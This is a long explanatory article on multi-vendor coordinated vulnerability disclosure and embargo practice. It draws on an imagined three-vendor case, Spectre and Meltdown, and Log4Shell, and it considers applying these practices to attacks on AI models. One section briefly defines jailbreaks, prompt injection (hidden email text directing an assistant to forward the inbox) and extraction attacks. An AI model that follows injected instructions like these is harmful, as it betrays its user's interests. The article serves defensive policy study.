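# Coordinated disclosure among many vendors, and whether it can work for attacks on AI models

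## What is an embargo among several vendors, and how is one run?

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and publishing it only at an agreed time. When the same flaw affects several companies' products, this is called multi-party disclosure. It depends on an embargo, an agreement that nobody publishes the flaw or a fix for it before a set date. Software and hardware companies have worked this way for decades. The best-known example is Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that became public in January 2018. Researchers who study AI models now face a similar problem, because an attack on one developer's model sometimes works on another's.

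A finder discovers the flaw and reports it. A vendor makes an affected product, and may be a large company or a handful of volunteers. A coordinator is a third party that notifies vendors, carries messages between them and manages the disclosure date, though many cases have no coordinator. Users run the product and stay exposed until they install the fix. The terms for relationships between vendors come from *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. An upstream vendor supplies a component to a downstream vendor, while peer vendors each make their own version of the same technology. Most finders accept coordinated disclosure. FIRST cites an internet survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of it and 4% went straight to full publication.

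### One flaw, three vendors

Suppose a finder discovers that a specially built image file lets an attacker take over any computer that opens it in a popular photo viewer made by a company called Alder. The finder emails the file to Alder's security address and explains how it works.

Alder's engineers first confirm the flaw by opening the file on a test machine and watching the viewer crash as the finder described. They then trace the faulty lines to sample code that the designers of the image format had put online. Somebody at Alder copied the lines years ago, and anyone else could have copied them too.

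Finding out who did is hard. A finder cannot see everyone who uses a shared piece of code, as FIRST points out, and vendors do not always track what they have borrowed. So Alder and the finder turn to a coordinator with contacts across the industry, who finds two more companies: Birch, which makes a web browser, and Cedar, which makes an imaging system for hospitals. People sometimes skip this step. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers pass requests to other programs. Someone found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it over the years, but nobody investigated what similar software it affected until 2016, when an exploit turned up in real use. That investigation led to 14 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws.

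The coordinator now notifies Birch and Cedar, and asks each to accept the embargo before seeing the report. This order follows *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, advice from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated multi-vendor cases. The parties then negotiate when the embargo will end. The finder offers 30 days from the report, Alder asks for 45, and Cedar wants 90 because hospitals test every update before they install it. Birch would accept any of these. They settle on day 45.

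Birch has a working fix on day 14, Alder on day 20 and Cedar on day 43. On day 45, at an agreed hour, all three release their updates and advisories. The advisories carry the same CVE number, so a hospital running both Birch's browser and Cedar's system can see that both have the same flaw. The finder publishes a full account the same day. Users then start installing the updates, which may take Cedar's customers weeks more.

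### Why the vendors wait for one another

Birch held back a working fix for 31 days, leaving its users unprotected, because releasing it would have revealed the flaw. An attacker can compare the browser before and after an update, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with the old ones. The attacker can then look for other products that use the same sample code. If Birch had released the fix on day 14, it would have protected its own users but helped attackers target hospitals that had no fix for another month.

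FIRST warns vendors that publishing a fix can disclose the same flaw in other vendors' components. Google Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reports that attackers study patches and quickly work out the full details, even when the vendor and finder withhold the technical description. The team considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if the patch isn't labelled as a security change.

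Long embargoes also have drawbacks. *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (Solar Designer, 2012), part of a discussion about how long Linux vendors should keep flaws secret, lists the benefits of a short embargo: vendors who finish early don't have to hold back their fixes as long, users get fixes sooner, and there is less time for a leak, for rediscovery (a second party finding the same flaw independently) or for a vendor to release early by mistake. Solar Designer was answering a colleague who thought a week was too short to prepare and test an update properly. Both were right, and every embargo length is a compromise between these concerns. The case for waiting is strongest when few others are likely to know of the flaw and the slow vendor's users have much to lose. It no longer holds once attackers have the flaw, because the embargo then keeps the information only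 from defenders.

### How CERT/CC runs a case

A finder who wants CERT/CC's help fills in a reporting form. Staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, they may decline a valid report because its severity is low or they are short of time. If they accept, they contact the vendors and handle the case on VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a shared web platform where the finder, the vendors and CERT/CC staff can read the same report and write to one another. The coordinator then doesn't have to relay every message, and vendors can learn from each other that a proposed fix does not work.

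An embargo can include more than the companies with something to fix. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff may also inform vendors whose products are not vulnerable, outside experts, sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites they believe to be at risk. To be included, someone must be able to contribute to the solution and have CERT/CC's trust.

At the end, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note, a public page that describes the flaw and lists the vendors it contacted, each with a status: affected, not affected or unknown. Vendors can add their own statements, which CERT/CC publishes even when it disagrees. The list of statuses may be the most useful part of the process for a user with products from a dozen companies.

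By default, CERT/CC publishes the note 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendors have fixes. (It tells vendors that the period starts when it first tries to contact them, which should be nearly the same date if it forwards reports promptly.) Staff shorten the period if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and lengthen it if the remedy means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a limit of 15 or 30 days would not realistically help. It also argues against open-ended secrecy, because without a credible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel that they must go public themselves to make the vendor act.

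### Other deadlines, and what they measure

Google Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor ships a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. A vendor that commits to shipping within two weeks after the deadline can get a 14-day extension. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is 7 days. The team enforces these limits but rarely has to publish a flaw that has no patch. By July 2025, it had done so for 95 flaws out of 2,131. The 90-day deadline still applies, and reports filed on 30 October 2026 have a deadline of 28 January 2027 in *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public tracker. By 3 November, six reports had passed their deadline unfixed, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

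The 90-day rule was designed mainly for cases with one finder and one vendor. Google Project Zero reports to whoever must write the fix and by default refuses to share reports with third parties. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patching and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Spectre and Meltdown were among ten exceptions to its deadlines and were published 216 days after being reported. Since July 2025, the team has also tried a partial remedy for downstream vendors. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly announces which product the report concerns and when the deadline falls, but gives no technical detail. Willis (2025) explained that a patch one vendor hands to another has not yet fixed anything for the phone's user, and that companies further down the chain need early notice.

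The linux-distros list, a private mailing list for people who package and distribute Linux, has the shortest of the well-known embargo limits. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days and prefers less than 7. If the fix is already in a public code repository, the list normally treats the flaw as public and sends the reporter to an open list. Actual cases stay close to these rules. In January 2025, Openwall recorded an embargo of just under five days for six flaws in rsync, a common file-copying tool. A year later, it recorded one of 14.15 days for a set of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, after the planned disclosure date slipped from 3 March to 10 March and then to whenever the patches appeared in the main Linux source code.

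The 14-, 45- and 90-day limits cover different amounts of work. The clock at linux-distros often starts late in the process. For flaws in the Linux kernel, Openwall requires the reporter to go to the kernel's security team first and wait for its fix before telling the list, so the 14 days cover packaging and testing. Project Zero's 90 days also cover writing the fix. CERT/CC's 45 days must cover all of this and the search for other vendors, so its limit is the tightest of the three for a case like that of Alder, Birch and Cedar.

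Some open-source projects shortened their time limits in 2026 because AI tools now find flaws quickly. CPANSec (2026), the security group for the main archive of Perl software, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14. GNOME (2026), which makes a Linux desktop, cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for reports from 1 August. These changes don't bind the larger coordinators, but they shorten the embargo that a mixed group of vendors can agree on.

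### The FIRST guidelines and the Vultron protocol

Most of the advice in the FIRST guidelines (version 1.1) is about preparing before a flaw is found. Vendors should publish a contact address and a disclosure policy with timelines, track the outside components in their products, and know their peers and suppliers well enough to reach them quickly. During a case, everyone should agree on expectations early and acknowledge each message. If several coordinators are involved, they should choose one to lead. Vendors should keep security fixes separate from new features where they can, because users put off updates that might break something. Legal threats against finders cause harm well beyond the individual case.

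FIRST recommends "a reasonable embargo period", with no standard length, unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or being exploited. When so many vendors are involved that the flaw may not stay secret, it suggests announcing that a flaw exists while withholding everything that would help an attacker find it. The OpenSSL project, whose encryption code runs in much of the internet, did roughly this in April 2016 when it gave five days' notice of a release that fixed several serious flaws.

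Vultron is more exact. CERT/CC first described it in 2022 as a protocol for multi-party disclosure, a common set of rules that different case-tracking tools could build in. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* reduces an embargo to five states, which apply to the case as a whole:

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| None | There is no embargo | A proposal moves the case to Proposed |
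| Proposed | Someone has suggested a date | Acceptance leads to Active, rejection back to None; a rival proposal leaves the case here |
| Active | The parties are keeping to a date | A proposed change leads to Revise, termination to Exited |
| Revise | The old date holds while the parties consider a new one | Acceptance returns the case to Active with the new date, rejection with the old one; termination leads to Exited |
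| Exited | The embargo is over | Nothing; this state is final |

The embargo stays in force during renegotiation, so a vendor can ask for more time without risking the time it already has.

A rule in CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* explains how Alder, Birch and Cedar reached day 45. The shortest proposed embargo takes effect initially, and the longer ones become proposed revisions. The parties accept the finder's 30 days at once, then consider the other dates from earliest to latest and stop at the first refusal. Everyone accepts 45 days, but the finder refuses 90, so the embargo stays at 45. CERT/CC justifies the rule by treating an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. If one party is willing to keep quiet for *n* days and another for *m*, they agree on the first min(*n*, *m*) days, so that is the longest embargo both will accept. A vendor gains nothing by rejecting a short offer, since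 the finder is free to publish without an embargo.

An embargo is not legally binding. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* treats it as a social agreement that anyone may decline or leave, because separate confidentiality contracts for every case would take too long. A party that breaks an embargo damages its reputation and may not be told about the next flaw. CERT/CC wants embargoes to have as few participants as the case allows, last no longer than necessary, and have a definite end. It argues that more people and more time both make failure more likely, but does not quantify either effect.

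The same reasoning applies to whom to tell and when. If a vendor has a policy of publishing everything within seven days and the embargo has three weeks to run, CERT/CC suggests notifying that vendor after two weeks. Companies that leak, or that must by law report flaws to a government agency the others distrust, may also be told late or not at all. This is harsh on those vendors and their users, who may still lack a fix when the flaw becomes public.

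Suppose that on day 25 an engineer at Cedar leaves a note about the flaw on a public web page. Under CERT/CC's *Early Termination*, the embargo must end immediately once information about the flaw is public, no matter who leaked it. Alder and Birch release the fixes they have ready. Cedar has none, so it publishes what advice it can, perhaps telling hospitals to block image files from outside. FIRST similarly recommends resetting the repair schedule, asking how much has leaked, and giving users an interim warning. For the linux-distros list, Openwall also requires the party that leaked to tell the reporter and the list urgently, investigate, and report how far the information spread and what changes the party will make.

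Deciding whether to end an embargo takes more judgement after an attack than after a leak. CERT/CC says that an embargo should end when there is evidence that adversaries are exploiting the flaw or have working exploit code, and may end when they know only the technical details. The wording is softer because an attacker who uses a flaw against a few chosen targets may be the only one who knows it, and publication could then help other attackers more than it helps defenders, as CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Interactions with the RM and EM Process Models* acknowledges. An embargo may also end early when enough vendors are ready. CERT/CC has no formula for "enough", but suggests weighing the ready vendors' market share, how fixes reach users, and the danger to public safety. A group would probably wait for Cedar because of the danger to public safety.

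No one has to publish when an embargo ends. Vultron advises each party to start with a plan for early termination, which seems wise because a leak would leave little time to write one.

### Attacks on AI models

Some attacks on AI systems fit this scheme easily. Many developers and hosting companies run their models with the same open-source serving software, which loads a model and answers requests. A flaw in that software is an ordinary software flaw, with faulty lines of code, a patch and a CVE number, so the image file example applies almost unchanged.

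Other attacks work on the model itself. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block, such as a fictional framing that draws out instructions for making a nerve agent. It is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, an email assistant might open a message whose invisible text directs it to forward the inbox to a stranger. In extraction, an attacker sends a model many chosen queries and recovers either private text from its training data or some of its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Any of these attacks may be transferable, meaning it works with little or no change on models from several developers, even when those developers share no code that anyone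 could search for. Developers have begun to offer reporting forms for such flaws.

For AI attacks, the vendor is usually the model's developer, and what it can do depends on how it distributes the model. Users reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a licensed host, so a change on those servers reaches everyone who uses them. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version, but existing copies stay the same until their owners replace them.

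## How did the Spectre and Meltdown embargo work, and why did it end early?

Alder, Birch and Cedar could each remove their flaw by correcting a few lines of code. Spectre and Meltdown exploited a method that nearly all modern processors use to save time, so there were no faulty lines to correct. Google Project Zero reported the weakness to the chip designers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. It became public on 3 January 2018, six days before the agreed date. By then some of the largest technology companies had fixes in place, while many smaller ones had never heard of the problem.

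### Why chips, software and clouds all needed fixes

A processor often has to wait for data from memory before it can determine which instruction comes next. To save time, it guesses the next instruction and starts executing it, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recent data that it can read much faster than main memory.

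Paul Kocher, one of the finders, explained at an October 2018 workshop how an attacker uses those traces, and the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre* describes his explanation. The attacker gets the processor to read a secret value while it is acting on a wrong guess, and then to read a second memory location whose address depends on that value. The processor throws away both results, but the second location stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of every candidate location. The cached one comes back fastest, so if that is location 65, the secret is 65.

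Horn (2018), the Project Zero researcher who reported the flaws, described three variants. The first two are called Spectre and the third is called Meltdown. On one Intel server processor, a program with an ordinary user's privileges read the operating system's protected memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. Another program, running inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others), read the host's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation.

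Cloud companies put many customers on the same physical machine, so one customer might have been able to read another's passwords. Browsers had a similar problem because they run code from every website a user visits. Google told its cloud customers that each of the three variants needed its own protection. Operating systems needed page-table isolation, which hides the memory of the kernel, the core of the system, from ordinary programs. Google's engineers devised Retpoline, a way of altering programs to block the second variant. Chip makers could reduce the danger by updating microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, but CERT/CC's Art Manion told the Senate that most of the flaws would need new chips for a full fix (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). Kocher thought it could be 30 years before manufacturers stopped making vulnerable designs altogether.

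### How the date moved from August to January

Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August 2017. Intel (2018) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a letter that Google extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes. AMD described two extensions in its letter, first to 3 January and then to 9 January, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* (2018). The companies therefore lost only the second extension to the leak.

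Other researchers were studying the same flaws at about the same time as Horn. His first report left out Meltdown because his team thought that reading the kernel's memory directly was unlikely to work. He later tested it, and reported it before another researcher, Anders Fogh, published an account in July 2017 of his own failed attempt. People at Graz University of Technology, Cyberus Technology and several other institutions also found the flaws independently, according to the FreeBSD Foundation's *Spectre and Meltdown in FreeBSD* (2018). Kocher sent his own report to Intel, Microsoft and other manufacturers.

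Poor communication used up some of the extra time. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports on a Black Hat security conference panel of staff from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, a Linux company. The finders had told the chip makers that Google itself did not know about the flaws, but the chip makers assumed that Horn had told the right people there. Google's incident-response team heard nothing until mid-July, 45 days after the report. Work on browsers began only in late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working attack on a browser.

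For five months, most vendors dealt with the chip makers separately. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Tyzenhaus, 2018), a CERT/CC presentation, quotes Microsoft's letter to Congress on the difference between this "hub-and-spoke" model and a "shared-bus" model, in which the affected companies talk to one another directly through calls, meetings and private mailing lists. This changed in early November, when the chip makers, the researchers and a few large vendors met in person. Eric Doerr of Microsoft called the meeting a turning point and credited a Google engineer with explaining Retpoline to Google's competitors. Matt Linton of Google said that until then the companies had all been afraid to talk to one another.

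These delays are part of the reason the embargo lasted so long, though nobody can say how much sooner the vendors would have finished if they had met in July.

### How outsiders worked it out

Linux developers do most of their work in public, so outsiders could see them adding page-table isolation to the kernel. The change would slow computers down, and it went in with little explanation. Manion dates the first public signs of the flaws to November 2017. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* recounts that experts then realised operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like critical processor flaws. The technology site The Register ran a story on 2 January. According to CyberScoop, a tweet brought wider scrutiny and forced the companies to publish quickly. Google (2018) said it did not wait until 9 January because of the public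 reports and the speculation in the press.

Intel's letter calls all this a leak, which suggests that somebody broke a promise, but much of the information came from fixes that Linux developers had posted openly. A contributor to *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, a thread on a FreeBSD mailing list, blamed a comment in an AMD patch, claiming the comment was so obvious that several teams worked out the flaw from it. This is one person's claim in a heated argument, and AMD's part in the early release remains uncertain.

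Doerr found it "honestly shocking" that the secret had lasted more than six months with thousands of people working on it. In Manion's experience, a case this large was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo.

### Who was inside and who was outside

Intel first developed fixes with a core group of companies, then gave certain computer makers and cloud providers the information they needed to install them, on condition that they kept it confidential until 9 January. Red Hat did not officially hear about the flaws until the end of November. Christopher Robinson, its representative on the Black Hat panel, said he had to be "very vocal" to get other commercial Linux companies included, even though those companies had helped to develop the fixes.

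FreeBSD, a free operating system separate from Linux, learned of the flaws even later. In the first message of the mailing-list thread *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, Tetlow (2018) told users that the project's security team had been briefed confidentially in late December, so its fixes would be late.

Many smaller cloud companies got no advance notice, although their larger competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft did. The French hosting company Scaleway contacted two others, Packet and OVH, and they set up a shared chat channel to tell one another about fixes as they appeared. Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports that Amazon's cloud division and core members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu teams later joined. More than 25 second-tier providers took part, according to Digital Journal. Exoscale, which joined the effort, blamed Intel in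 its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* for leaving providers with "very little means to properly prepare". At the time, only one of Exoscale's sites had protection against all the published flaws.

CERT/CC also learned of the flaws only from the public announcements on 3 January, as did US-CERT, the US government's team for warning about computer-security threats.

### What the companies told Congress

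In January 2018, the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Apple, Amazon, AMD, ARM, Google, Intel and Microsoft. It asked why they had imposed an embargo, who had proposed it, and whether they had considered its effects on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy companies. All seven replied that they had followed standard industry practice.

The companies were less clear about who had been in charge, but generally said that Project Zero set the embargo after consulting them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, Google presented its researchers in its letter as a neutral party that finds flaws and notifies vendors, and said that the vendors decided whether to tell governments. Linton later said that the chip makers "owned the embargo". These accounts are compatible if Project Zero set the date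 and the chip makers chose the participants. But no independent coordinator had the job of looking for companies that both had missed.

Intel said it did not tell the US government earlier because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. It added that an attacker had to run untrusted code on the target machine, which most industrial control systems do not allow. Intel argued that telling the operators of such systems would not have produced fixes any faster and would have increased the risk of a leak. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the news came out first.

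This argument is mainly about the time needed to develop fixes, but operators of essential services also need time to test and install them. According to Federal Times' *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (2018), Senator John Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote to CERT/CC in July 2018 that it was unclear whether companies had had enough time for either.

At a Senate hearing on 11 July, senators mostly asked about the government's exclusion. Intel declined an invitation to testify. Thune, who chaired the hearing, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, while some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had known about the flaws. He conceded that telling Huawei was perhaps necessary, but said it raised further questions about supply chain security, according to MeriTalk (2018). Intel had reportedly alerted Chinese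 customers before American officials, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*. In its letter to the House, Intel had not named the customers it told.

Joyce Kim of ARM was the only industry witness, and reports of her testimony differ. According to MeriTalk, she said ARM notified the manufacturers that use its designs and then the government, both before publication. This contradicts Thune's count. Nextgov reports that ARM told some customers within 10 days of learning about the flaws but didn't tell government officials because the situation was unprecedented. Since none of the seven companies told US-CERT or CERT/CC, any early notice from ARM presumably went to another agency.

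Manion told the senators that the government had probably heard about the flaws too late, and that he was "stumped" about why. He added that Microsoft's programme for warning qualified governments five days before publication would also have been too late. The release was planned for 9 January, so the warning would have gone out on the 4th, a day after the flaws became public. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider ways of requiring the government's suppliers to report promptly, but Thune said he would prefer a solution without legislation.

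### Which fixes were ready

Intel told the House that significant mitigations were "already available and in place" when the news came out, but Fortune (2018) reported on 4 January that cloud companies were rushing to apply patches and that none was available for Spectre. Google said the same day, in *More details about mitigations for the CPU Speculative Execution issue* (2018), that it had already installed Retpoline, which blocks one form of Spectre, on its own systems. Its customers therefore had protection that the owner of an ordinary server lacked. Apple had also started work on fixes early, according to AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government*.

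| Product | Position around 3 January 2018 | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own systems | Page-table isolation and Retpoline in use | Negligible slowdown from Retpoline | Google |
| Apple's devices | Mac fixes had begun in December | iPhone fixes and more Mac fixes followed in January | AppleInsider |
| Windows | Updates released | Some antivirus products stopped working and some AMD machines would not start | Manion |
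| Windows 7 and Server 2008 | Meltdown updates released | The first updates let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer | Manion |
| Intel microcode | First updates on their way to users | The updates made machines unstable, and Intel withdrew them | Manion |
| FreeBSD | Fixes delayed | An advisory dealing with Meltdown and the second Spectre variant came later | Tetlow, FreeBSD (2018) |

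The antivirus problem arose even though Microsoft had told several antivirus companies about the flaws in advance. Either the warning missed some of the affected products or their makers had too little time. Manion testified that the conflict also seriously affected users' ability to receive later security updates. A fix for one flaw could therefore leave a computer open to others. The computers of some State Department staff and contractors crashed after installing updates, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

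Kocher blamed the unstable microcode on a rush that left little time for testing. But Intel had known about the first two variants for seven months, so six more days would probably not have made much difference. Secrecy may also have contributed, because vendors could test only with companies inside the embargo, and some faults appeared in particular combinations, such as Lenovo computers running SUSE Linux or Windows machines using a certain VPN program.

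Even a sound fix slowed computers down, because clearing traces from the cache takes time. Manion warned that owners of busy servers might have to buy more of them to maintain performance. He advised operators of industrial and safety-critical systems to test the updates thoroughly before installing them. He thought the updates might not improve security much on an individual's own computer. The organisations with the most to lose from a faulty update therefore needed advance notice, and many of them had none.

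### Was the embargo a success?

Manion called the process "reasonably successful". Competing chip makers had cooperated on security, and major software and service companies had protected many users at once. There was also no known attack during the embargo, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. Another witness, Sri Sridharan of the Florida Center for Cybersecurity, noted that nobody had a way to track whether attackers had used the flaws.

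But Manion also thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. CERT/CC usually tells more organisations than these companies did, yet he knew of only a few leaks by those it had privately notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. This record is reassuring about ordinary cases but less useful for judging a flaw in almost every computer, which attracts far more interest from the press and attackers.

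His testimony suggests a way to include more people without trusting all of them for seven months. The companies that can fix the original component hear first, followed by those that build on it. In rare cases, major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure also hear shortly before publication. He also argued that an embargo should be shorter when it involves more companies. Robinson said at Black Hat that some participants don't need the full technical details. A small cloud company, for example, could have planned to restart its servers without knowing how to read their memory.

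By this standard, keeping the group small was easier to defend in June than in December. In June nobody had a fix, and a leak would have left every vendor exposed for months. By late December, the major vendors had fixes nearly ready, thousands of people knew about the flaws, and clues were already public. Telling more cloud companies then would have added some risk of an early release, but an early release would have shortened the embargo by days, and the embargo ended early even without telling them.

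The companies do not seem to have excluded smaller rivals deliberately. Linton said Google used objective criteria to decide whom to include, which covered chip designers, developers of certain drivers, and people who maintained operating systems or virtual-machine software. A company that only rented out servers would not qualify. FreeBSD plainly would qualify, yet it learned of the flaws only in late December. The criteria favoured large firms in practice, because Google and Microsoft wrote the relevant software and also ran clouds. Their cloud businesses could prepare months before a competitor such as Packet knew it had a problem.

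### How later processor flaws were handled

Researchers soon found related flaws. Rackspace, a cloud company, lists two more variants disclosed on 21 May 2018 and another flaw, L1 Terminal Fault, disclosed on 14 August. At the July hearing, Thune said several companies had given the federal government more than a month's notice of new variants, probably the May ones. Robinson thought vendors were collaborating much better than before January, partly because the people involved now knew one another.

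Examples of smaller firms receiving notice are harder to find. When Google researchers discovered Reptar, a later flaw in Intel processors, Google gave Intel a 90-day deadline. Hussin writes in *The tale of Google's response to Reptar CPU vulnerability* that the two companies then shared the mitigation with "other large industry players". This avoided the slow start of 2017, but the early recipients were still large companies.

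Linux kernel developers made a more formal change by adopting a process for flaws like Spectre and Meltdown, set out in the kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. A security team handles these flaws, separate from the one that handles ordinary software flaws. Someone who reports a hardware flaw contacts this team, which sets up an encrypted mailing list for the case and names the kernel developers who should hear first. The reporter should also list every other organisation that knows or ought to know. The listed organisations can then find one another, which the hub-and-spoke arrangement of 2017 had made difficult.

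The developers can bring in more experts as they need them. If an expert's employer is not yet on the list, the developers tell the reporter, who has five working days to object and is otherwise taken to consent. A chip maker can still raise a compelling objection, but the work no longer has to wait for it to approve each invitation.

The security team cannot sign confidentiality agreements because it is not a formal body. Developers instead pledge to keep the information secret under a memorandum of understanding. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to the current case and future ones. Developers may not discuss the flaw outside the list or test patches on shared company machines, where colleagues might see them.

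Under the kernel process, developers also ask for the shortest embargo that lets everyone develop, test and prepare the fixes, and they object to extensions that merely suit the date of a conference talk. Public work on Linux continues during an embargo, so each extra week means more work adapting the hidden patches to the changing kernel.

None of this gives smaller distributors or cloud companies early access, because the kernel developers publish their fixes to everyone at the same moment. Cook's 2023 change to the text, *Documentation*, made the lack of advance notice explicit and said that list members should keep "total radio silence" during an embargo. A large cloud company may still know early if its engineers are helping to write the fix, but a small one without kernel developers can't start testing until the day of publication.

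## Why did Log4Shell become public before most users could patch?

When Log4Shell, a flaw in the free software Log4j, became public in December 2021, almost no company that used Log4j, large or small, had advance notice. The finder had reported it privately 15 days earlier, but only to the volunteers who maintain the software. The volunteers could get a fix to affected companies only by publishing it, so almost nobody could start patching until attackers knew about the flaw too.

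### How the flaw got into thousands of products

Most programs keep a log, a running record of what they have done. A web shop might log each failed login with the username the visitor typed. Log4j is a library of ready-made code that keeps logs for programs written in Java. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects.

The fullest account of the case is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by a panel of US officials and company security experts. The board traced the flaw to July 2013, when an outside contributor asked for a feature that would let Log4j look up data through JNDI, a Java directory service, and supplied the code, which the maintainers accepted. From then on, Log4j carried out any lookup instruction in a message it logged, even when that meant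 fetching a program from a stranger's computer and running it. An attacker could take over the server by typing such an instruction into the web shop's username box, without a password or a mistake by anyone at the shop. US government analysts rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

Developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and by mid-December almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it, not counting commercial products. A company selling payroll software might have shipped Log4j without choosing it, because its product included a reporting tool that used Log4j. Apache couldn't warn that company because, like most open-source projects, it doesn't know who uses its code.

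In principle, a vendor can look for Log4j in a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that use these lists, and none reported finding a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one. The lists often left out version numbers, and companies had few ways to search them automatically.

### From a private report to a public flaw

On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache's security address and the committee that runs its logging project. The engineer pointed out the faulty code and included a working demonstration.

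Apache set out to write a fix as quickly as possible. On 29 and 30 November, its developers posted two proposed changes in Log4j's public code repository. One was titled "Restrict LDAP access via JNDI", which named both the feature at fault and the kind of server an attacker would use. The developers' discussion of it was also public. The developers added the fix to the main code on 5 December and tagged a release candidate, a trial version, the next day. They did not publish a security advisory.

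On 9 December, the Alibaba engineer emailed again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack. Reports of real attacks then appeared on Twitter. Apache released the fix on 10 December, earlier than it had planned, and published the flaw's CVE entry the same day.

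Nobody has established how BoundaryX learned of the flaw, and the company did not answer the board's questions. BoundaryX's post analysed the release candidate, so the board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the new code, but it could not confirm this. If so, Log4Shell became public much as the clues to Meltdown did, through developers working in the open.

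The board recommended that projects treat a public code change that fixes a security flaw as disclosing the flaw, and release an advisory at the same time. Google Project Zero and the linux-distros list take the same view. Under this rule, Apache would have had to release an advisory for Log4j on 29 November, before it had a finished fix. Apache would have done better to write the fix in private.

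The 15 days of partial secrecy do not seem to have done much harm. One technology company saw the flaw being used over two days from 1 December, but thought the activity looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The board examined classified and public information and found no other sign of use before 9 December. This is only moderately reassuring, because few organisations would have known what to look for.

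### Four releases in 18 days

The first fix, Log4j 2.15.0, was incomplete. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs*, some unusual configurations were still vulnerable to an attack that could make a program stop working. Apache later decided that the remaining flaw was more serious. Its vulnerability page describes a way for attackers to run their own code and rates the flaw's severity at 9.0.

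Once the flaw was public, researchers examined Log4j closely and found more flaws. The table combines the board's dates with severity scores from The Hacker News' *Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) and the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*.

| Release | Problem it addressed | CVE entry published | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | The original flaw | 10 December | 10.0 |
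| 2.16.0 | The incomplete first fix | 14 December | 9.0 |
| 2.17.0 | An attacker could make a program stop working | 18 December | 7.5 |
| 2.17.1 | An attacker who could change the logging settings could run code | 28 December | 6.6 |

A company that installed the first release immediately had to update three more times to remove all four flaws. The version numbers also caused confusion, because the board and The Hacker News list 2.16.0 as the fix for the second flaw, while Apache's page lists 2.17.0. Companies on older versions of Java needed separate releases. Companies still using Log4j 1.2 had a related flaw with no fix, and had to move to version 2.

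Within four days of the fix's release, outside researchers found a serious flaw in it that the volunteers had missed for two weeks. A few expert reviewers might have caught it during a short embargo. More time alone might not have helped, since Intel had seven months and still released unstable updates. First fixes for attacks on AI models may also be incomplete.

### What attackers did, and what the response cost

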